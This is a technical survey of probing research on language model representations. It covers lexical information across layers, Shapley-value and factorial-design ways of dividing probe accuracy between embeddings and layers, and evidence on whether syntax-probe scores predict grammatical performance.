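In RoBERTa, deeper layers gradually lost the part-of-speech information that comes from the word itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found a similar decline across 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B. In the early layers of English models, their linear probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy then fell with depth, most in BERT-style models and least in large decoders. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25%. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed near 90% to 100% at every layer in English. The tasks themselves may explain part of this contrast, since there are far more base forms than inflections and the probes made most of their errors on rare ones.

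The residual stream keeps much of the word's identity available. In the middle layers, Li and Subramani's probes for the base form scored roughly 60% to 90% on the residual stream, but 20% to 40% on the outputs of the attention heads alone.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tried to recover the exact input token from the layers of newer models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and an embedding model based on Qwen3. Their probe applies a linear transformation to a token's vector and finds the closest entry in the model's input embedding table. Accuracy is high in the earliest layers, falls to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovers, and drops again near the end.

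They also tested whether shared words make a model represent sentences as similar. Each test compares an original sentence with a paraphrase in different words and a near copy that has almost the same words but another meaning. In one test, a motorcycle is parked inside a building in the original and outside it in the near copy. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the near copy. Failures occurred at every depth, even in models trained to judge similarity of meaning, and were most common in the middle layers, where the probe had the most trouble finding the token. Word choice can evidently affect the distances between sentence vectors even where a linear probe can't easily identify the individual words.

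An older, often cited result seems to show the opposite. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported that a static embedding explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He collected each word's vectors from different sentences and computed the share of their variance that lies along a single direction. He then subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words, because all the vectors in a layer tend to point in similar directions.

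Ethayarajh's percentages probably describe how a word's vectors vary around their own average. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, the vectors of two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If the percentages were measured from zero, one direction would cover around 60% of the vectors' squared length, but his figure for GPT-2 before the subtraction is about 30%. A static embedding is the same in every sentence, so it can't account for this variation, however well it identifies the word. The low figure shows that context moves a word's vector in many different directions.

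A linear probe can also identify a word easily when the word's identity accounts for little of the variance. Suppose the vectors of "read" and "book" have 768 numbers, and context makes each number vary with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a variance of 768. If the two words are equally common and their average vectors are 8 units apart, each average is 4 units from the midpoint, so the difference between the words adds 4² = 16, or 2% of the total variance of 784. But along the line that joins the two averages, the standard deviation is still 1, so the midpoint is four standard deviations from each average. A linear probe that uses this line would confuse the words about 3 times in 100,000.

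Ethayarajh built a static vector for each word from the main direction of its contextual vectors, and those from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText on most of his tests of word meaning. Zhao and colleagues averaged a word's BERT vectors over many sentences and predicted semantic classes better from the averages than from any other static embedding they tried. A probe on a deep layer can therefore score well by recognizing words, even when the vectors vary greatly with context, so its score needs a lexical baseline as much as an early layer's does.

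## Can probe accuracy be divided into shares?

Several results so far have been percentages. For example, learned weights account for over 70% of what ELMo adds to its embeddings. These figures come from comparing trained layers with random layers, both on top of trained embeddings. To divide a probe's score between the embeddings and the layers, an experiment has to vary both.

### Four versions of one model

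Medical researchers run a similar experiment when they test two treatments in one trial, giving some patients treatment A, some B, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) explains how to analyze this two-by-two factorial design. In probing, the treatments are trained embeddings and trained layers, and the fully random model corresponds to the patients who get neither. Acs and colleagues' mBERT scores, averaged over their 247 grammatical tasks, fill three of the four cells.

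| Embeddings | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.0 | *x* (not measured) |
| Trained | 73.5 | 90.4 |

Training both parts adds 23.4 points to the fully random model's score. The embeddings' share of this gain depends on the order in which the trained parts are added. Trained embeddings add 73.5 − 67.0 = 6.5 points if they come first, while the layers are still random, and 90.4 − *x* if they come last, on top of trained layers. Likewise, trained layers add *x* − 67.0 points if they come first and 90.4 − 73.5 = 16.9 if they come last. The main effect of a part is the average of its two gains.

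The interaction is the difference between those two gains. For the layers, it is

(90.4 − 73.5) − (*x* − 67.0) = 83.9 − *x*,

and the embeddings give the same result. A positive interaction means that each part is worth more when the other is trained. A negative one means that the parts overlap, so that each supplies some of what the other would have supplied.

If the embeddings are counted first, they account for 6.5 points and the layers for 16.9, or 28% and 72%. If the layers are counted first, the embeddings account for 90.4 − *x* points and the layers for *x* − 67.0. The two splits agree only if *x* is 83.9, where the interaction is zero.

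### Averaging over both orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. With two parts there are two orders. If *v* is the probe's accuracy with the listed parts trained, the value of the embeddings is

φ(embeddings) = ½[*v*(embeddings) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(layers)] = ½(6.5 + 90.4 − *x*).

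The value of the layers is ½(*x* − 67.0 + 16.9), and the two parts' values add up to 23.4 for any *x*. With only two parts, the Shapley value equals the main effect.

The table shows the division for two values of *x*. Both are hypothetical, chosen only to show how much depends on the missing cell.

| | If *x* were 67 | If *x* were 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings added first | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Embeddings added last | 23.4 | 5.4 |
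| Shapley value of the embeddings | 14.95 (64%) | 5.95 (25%) |
| Layers added first | 0 | 18.0 |
| Layers added last | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Shapley value of the layers | 8.45 (36%) | 17.45 (75%) |
| Interaction | 16.9 | −1.1 |

The embeddings' share of the gain is almost two thirds in one case and a quarter in the other, although the three measured scores are identical. There is little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. In Zhong, Friedman and Chen's test of BERT's factual answers, pretrained layers with random embeddings recovered 12% of the gain from pretraining the whole model. If the fraction were the same here, *x* would be about 70 and the embeddings' share 58%. But filling in a fact is a different task from labeling a verb's tense, and BERT's output in that test also depended on the randomized embeddings.

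Measuring *x* would let us calculate the shares, but not settle how to interpret them. A low *x* may only reflect the mismatch between pretrained layers and random embeddings, but the formula includes the lost points in the embeddings' share.

The embeddings' value also equals 6.5 + ½(83.9 − *x*), their gain when added first plus half of the interaction. The rule therefore splits the interaction equally between the parts. In the earlier example, an attention layer finds time words like "yesterday" by a component their embeddings share. If replacing either part with random values reduces a tense probe to guessing, the whole gain is interaction, and each part gets 50% of it, no matter how much more complicated the layer's job is than the embeddings'.

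The case for the Shapley value rests on its mathematical properties. *MM-SHAP* (2022), which applies the method to models that combine images and text, lists four: the values add up to the whole outcome (efficiency), two players that contribute equally get the same amount (symmetry), a player that contributes nothing gets zero (dummy), and the values from separate games can be averaged (additivity). Because of additivity, the Shapley value computed from Acs and colleagues' average accuracies equals the average of the values for their 247 tasks.

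The average of percentage shares across tasks can differ from the share of the total points. If the embeddings supply 10 of 20 points on one task and 2 of 2 on another, their average share is 75%, but they supply 12 of the 22 points in total, or 55%.

Random variation affects the interaction more than the shares. If the four scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point each, the standard deviation is also 1 point for the Shapley value but 2 points for the interaction. An interaction of −1.1 would then be indistinguishable from zero. Walter and Belo report the same difficulty in medicine, where factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions, even though small interactions can substantially bias the average effect of a treatment.

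### Eight versions when position counts too

mBERT also learns a table of position vectors. Treating it as a third part doubles the number of models to eight, which in the three-letter code are TTT, TTR, TRT, RTT, TRR, RTR, RRT and RRR. Acs and colleagues' three models are TTT, TTR and RRR, if their random embedding layer includes random position vectors. Five cells are then missing.

With embeddings *E*, position *P* and layers *L*, there are six possible orders. The embeddings come first in two of them and last in two, so their Shapley value is

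φ(*E*) = ⅓[*v*(*E*) − *v*(none)] + ⅙[*v*(*EP*) − *v*(*P*)] + ⅙[*v*(*EL*) − *v*(*L*)] + ⅓[*v*(*EPL*) − *v*(*PL*)].

A main effect weights each of the four gains by ¼. It differs from the Shapley value by one twelfth of the three-way interaction, which is how much training one part changes the interaction between the other two. If the three-way interaction is not zero, the main effects don't add up to the total, but the Shapley values still do.

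Each additional part doubles the number of models. Splitting BERT into its embeddings, position vectors and 12 layers gives 14 parts and 16,384 combinations, each of which needs at least one random draw and a newly trained probe.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a shortcut for large models that treats each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a player. Performance falls to chance when many layers are missing, so the method removes at most four. It also assumes that a layer interacts mostly with its neighbors, which further reduces the number of combinations. For a model with 64 such layers, the paper's formula gives 248 combinations instead of 2⁶⁴. The resulting values measure what a layer contributes to a nearly complete model, and they need not sum to the model's whole gain.

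### How the scale changes the answer

Whether a gain of a few points is large depends on how much room there was for improvement. Tenney and colleagues report that ELMo raises the F1 score for part of speech from 90.4, with embeddings alone, to 96.7. This gain of 6.3 points removes 66% of the remaining error, which is the distance between the embeddings' score and 100. The gain is 22.1 points on relations between nouns, or 50% of the remaining error, and 8.7 points on coreference, or 35%. Of these three tasks, part of speech therefore benefits least from context in points, but most as a share of the remaining error.

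The choice of scale can also change the sign of an interaction. Walter and Belo define interaction for differences between rates, ratios of rates and ratios of odds, and point out that having none on one scale implies having some on another. With the hypothetical *x* of 85, trained layers add 18.0 points of accuracy when the embeddings are random and 16.9 when they are trained, so the parts overlap slightly. The result is different for the odds of a correct answer (accuracy divided by error rate). Trained layers multiply these odds by 2.8 when the embeddings are random (from 2.0 to 5.7) and by 3.4 when they are trained (from 2.8 to 9.4), so each part has a larger effect when the other is trained.

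The Shapley shares change much less. With log odds, the embeddings' share is 27% instead of 25% if *x* is 85, and 60% instead of 64% if *x* is 67. In this example, the missing cell affects the shares far more than the scale does, though the scale would matter more if the scores were closer to 100%.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the values in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics study, gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. For mBERT, an *x* below 67.0 would be such a reversal, since trained layers would help with trained embeddings and hurt with random ones. If *x* lay between 67.0 and 90.4, some rescaling would remove the interaction.

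### Dividing the input instead of the model

Acs and colleagues computed Shapley values for the words in the sentence, not for parts of the model. Their nine players are the target word, the three nearest positions on each side, and everything farther away on the left and on the right. They removed a player by masking its words, and trained probes for all 2⁹ = 512 combinations on each task. The Shapley values divide the probe's gain in accuracy from the fully masked sentence, where it does about as well as always guessing the most common label, to the full sentence.

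| Model | Target word | Words before it | Words after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 58.9% | 24.3% | 16.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| Letter-by-letter LSTM | 79.0% | 15.7% | 5.3% |

The words before the target matter more than the words after it in all three models. Since none of the architectures favors one direction, Acs and colleagues attribute this to the languages.

Such a share depends strongly on the order in which the inputs are added, as their other scores show. A probe on mBERT's embedding layer, which has access only to the target word, gets 80%. This is 39 points above the majority class, or 79% of the 49.4-point gap between the majority class and the full model. Masking the target word while keeping the rest of the sentence lowers accuracy by 14.6 points, or 30% of the gap. The target word's share is therefore roughly 79% if it is added first and 30% if it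 is added last, because the context can often replace it. Its Shapley value of 58.9% lies between the two.

Adding two positions to any combination improves the score by exactly the sum of their values only if the positions don't interact, but Acs and colleagues state this without the condition. For Hindi proper nouns, the target word has a negative value (−12%) on case tasks, while the word after it has a value of about 72%. On average over the combinations, a probe does slightly better without the noun, because the following postposition determines the case.

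The target word's 58.9% is not the embeddings' share of mBERT's score, because the layers also process the target word and the context words' vectors also start as embeddings. Masking a word removes information from the sentence, whereas randomizing part of the model removes what that part learned.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also divide information rather than weights, averaging over several kinds of missing context. They trained probes to tell which relation, if any, holds between two nouns from different sentences, such as hypernymy ("bird" is a hypernym of "robin"), part–whole or synonymy. The probes used final-layer vectors from three models of different families: ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT; LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in masked words over several steps; and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which predicts each word from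 those before it. No noun appeared in both the training and test data, even in a different form.

For each model, Cao and colleagues produced six versions of the vectors, with the word either present or hidden under each of three attention states. Attention was normal, limited to each token itself, or spread equally over all tokens. They trained new probes on each version and subtracted the scores of probes trained on random vectors from the results. The loss from removing the word is the drop in score when the word is hidden, averaged over the three attention states. The loss from removing correct context is the drop from normal to altered attention, averaged over the versions with the word present and hidden.

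The table shows the results for hypernymy, as F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 after subtracting the random baseline.

| Model | Score with word and context | Loss without the word | Loss without correct context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LLaDA | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

For nearly all the relations, the word matters more than the context for LLaMA, while the context matters more for the other two models. LLaDA scores 0.17 at recognizing that one thing has another as a part, and its score falls by 0.15 without correct context but only 0.03 without the word. The pattern changes when probes trained on direct pairs have to recognize indirect ones, such as "robin" and "animal". LLaMA's score then falls by 0.24 without the word and rises by 0.07 when its attention is disturbed.

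These losses can't be read as shares of the score. LLaDA's losses on hypernymy add up to 0.29, more than its 0.19 margin over the random baseline, probably because vectors without word or context score below that baseline. The averaging also gives two thirds of the weight in the word's loss to states in which the context is already damaged, so if a word matters more in those states, its loss comes out larger than it would be in normal use. Testing only one kind of damaged attention would have given different averages for the same model.

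Cao and colleagues suggest that the models differ because ModernBERT and LLaDA learn to predict words from the context on both sides, while LLaMA uses only the context on the left. Part of the difference may also come from how they hid the word. In ModernBERT and LLaDA they replaced it with a mask, whose vector could still draw on the rest of the sentence. For LLaMA they used the vector of the preceding word, which contains nothing about the words after the noun. LLaMA's drop in score without the word therefore includes the effect of a shorter context. The scores are low, at no more than 0.27 for any real relation, so small changes in them can change the shares.

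### Whether a share means anything

Researchers who report shares see them as a useful summary, because a large model's accuracy depends jointly on hundreds of components and some decisions, such as which components to study first, need a ranking. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applies Shapley values to single attention heads, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It cites the method's theoretical guarantees and the practical advantage that the score being divided doesn't have to be differentiable. Accuracy isn't differentiable, so gradient-based methods can't divide it directly. Shapley values also avoid an arbitrary choice between adding embeddings first and adding layers first, because they average over both orders.

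The opposing view is that parts trained together have no separate contributions to add up. Biologists face the same problem when they ask how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Northcott, a philosopher of science, argues that analysis of variance, the standard statistical tool for such divisions, is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. In the tense example above, the shares are 50% and 50%, but neither the embeddings nor the layer produces anything without the other, so it is more accurate to say that the model needs both.

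Experiments that let one part adapt to the other support this objection. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) studies networks that learn which words fit which roles in an event, such as a knife as the instrument of cutting. When training could update the embeddings, random starting vectors did as well as pretrained GloVe vectors, and both reached 96.7% accuracy in predicting a word's role. When the embeddings were frozen, GloVe did much better on every task. The measured contribution of pretrained embeddings therefore depends on whether training can update them, even on the same task.

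Zhong and Andreas provide a more extreme case. Their random transformers solved all four algorithmic tasks although training changed only the embeddings and the output matrix. On modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as other researchers had found in fully trained models. The layers learned nothing, so their weights would get no credit for the perfect score. A fully trained model can solve the same task with layers that did learn, and a two-by-two experiment might give them much of the credit. The shares would therefore describe the solution that training found, not how much each part can contribute.

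People who disagree about how to divide probe accuracy can still agree on the measured gaps. For example, trained layers add 16.9 points to mBERT's score when the embeddings are trained. If a study publishes all four scores, readers can calculate the contributions in either order, their average and the interaction. They can't recover the scores from a single percentage.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers an alternative to dividing accuracy into shares. It keeps the embeddings fixed, randomizes the transformer blocks 100 times, and tests whether the trained model beats the resulting distribution of scores. When a linear probe predicts spatial information from the vectors, passing them through random blocks lowers the probe's *R*² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model scores higher, and by the final layers it leads by about 25 standard deviations of the random models'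 scores.

This test reliably shows that the layers learned something about space, but the figure of 25 standard deviations doesn't measure how much they learned. If the random models' scores hardly vary, even a small improvement is many standard deviations. A layer may also contain the property without beating the random models. The position paper makes this point about part of speech, much of which a linear probe can read from the embeddings and can still read after random layers.

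### Probe scores and the model's own grammar

Even an undisputed share would describe only the probe's accuracy. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether that accuracy predicts how well models handle grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. These were Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. They then ran the probes on the grammatical sentences of BLiMP, which has 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

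Before training the probes, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vectors in deeper layers to reduce the influence of word meaning. The probe scores should therefore depend less on the embeddings than usual, although the subtraction can't remove embedding information that the layers have copied or transformed.

Across the 32 models, higher probe scores did not reliably go with better grammar. For the structural probe, a 10-point increase in UUAS corresponded to a 1.3-point increase in BLiMP accuracy, but the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12) and explained about 5% of the variation. The relationship was equally weak for the variant, and the estimate was zero for the probe that predicts the word each word depends on.

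The result is weaker evidence of no relationship than it may appear, because a modest relationship could easily go undetected among 32 models with such similar scores. Most had a UUAS between about 65% and 80% and a BLiMP accuracy between about 78% and 86%.

Of the 13 kinds of grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself") showed a significant relationship with the tree-distance probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this relationship is real, because a control probe with a non-syntactic target also predicted performance on one kind of grammar test, irregular word forms. The control probe learned only how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, and compared only words with the same part of speech.

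Comparisons within each model avoid the problem of narrow ranges. For four of the hardest tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the model chose the right sentence of each pair. They also checked whether the structural probe found the one link in the tree that the choice seems to depend on, such as the link between a verb and its subject. On three of the four tests, the two results disagreed for 40% to 60% of the sentences in most models, so finding the link was a weak predictor of a correct choice.

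They also compared the probe's UUAS on sentences from pairs that a model got right and pairs that the model got wrong. In only 8 of the 67 tests, UUAS was significantly higher for the pairs the model got right in at least five models.

If the layers' share of a syntax probe's accuracy were 75%, that would therefore not show that the layers' syntax accounts for 75%, or any particular part, of the model's grammatical ability. These results also don't show that the models don't use the trees that the probes find. Agarwal and colleagues did not change the vectors to see whether the models' choices changed, so the weak correlation could appear whether a tree plays no role in the choice or plays a role alongside other information.
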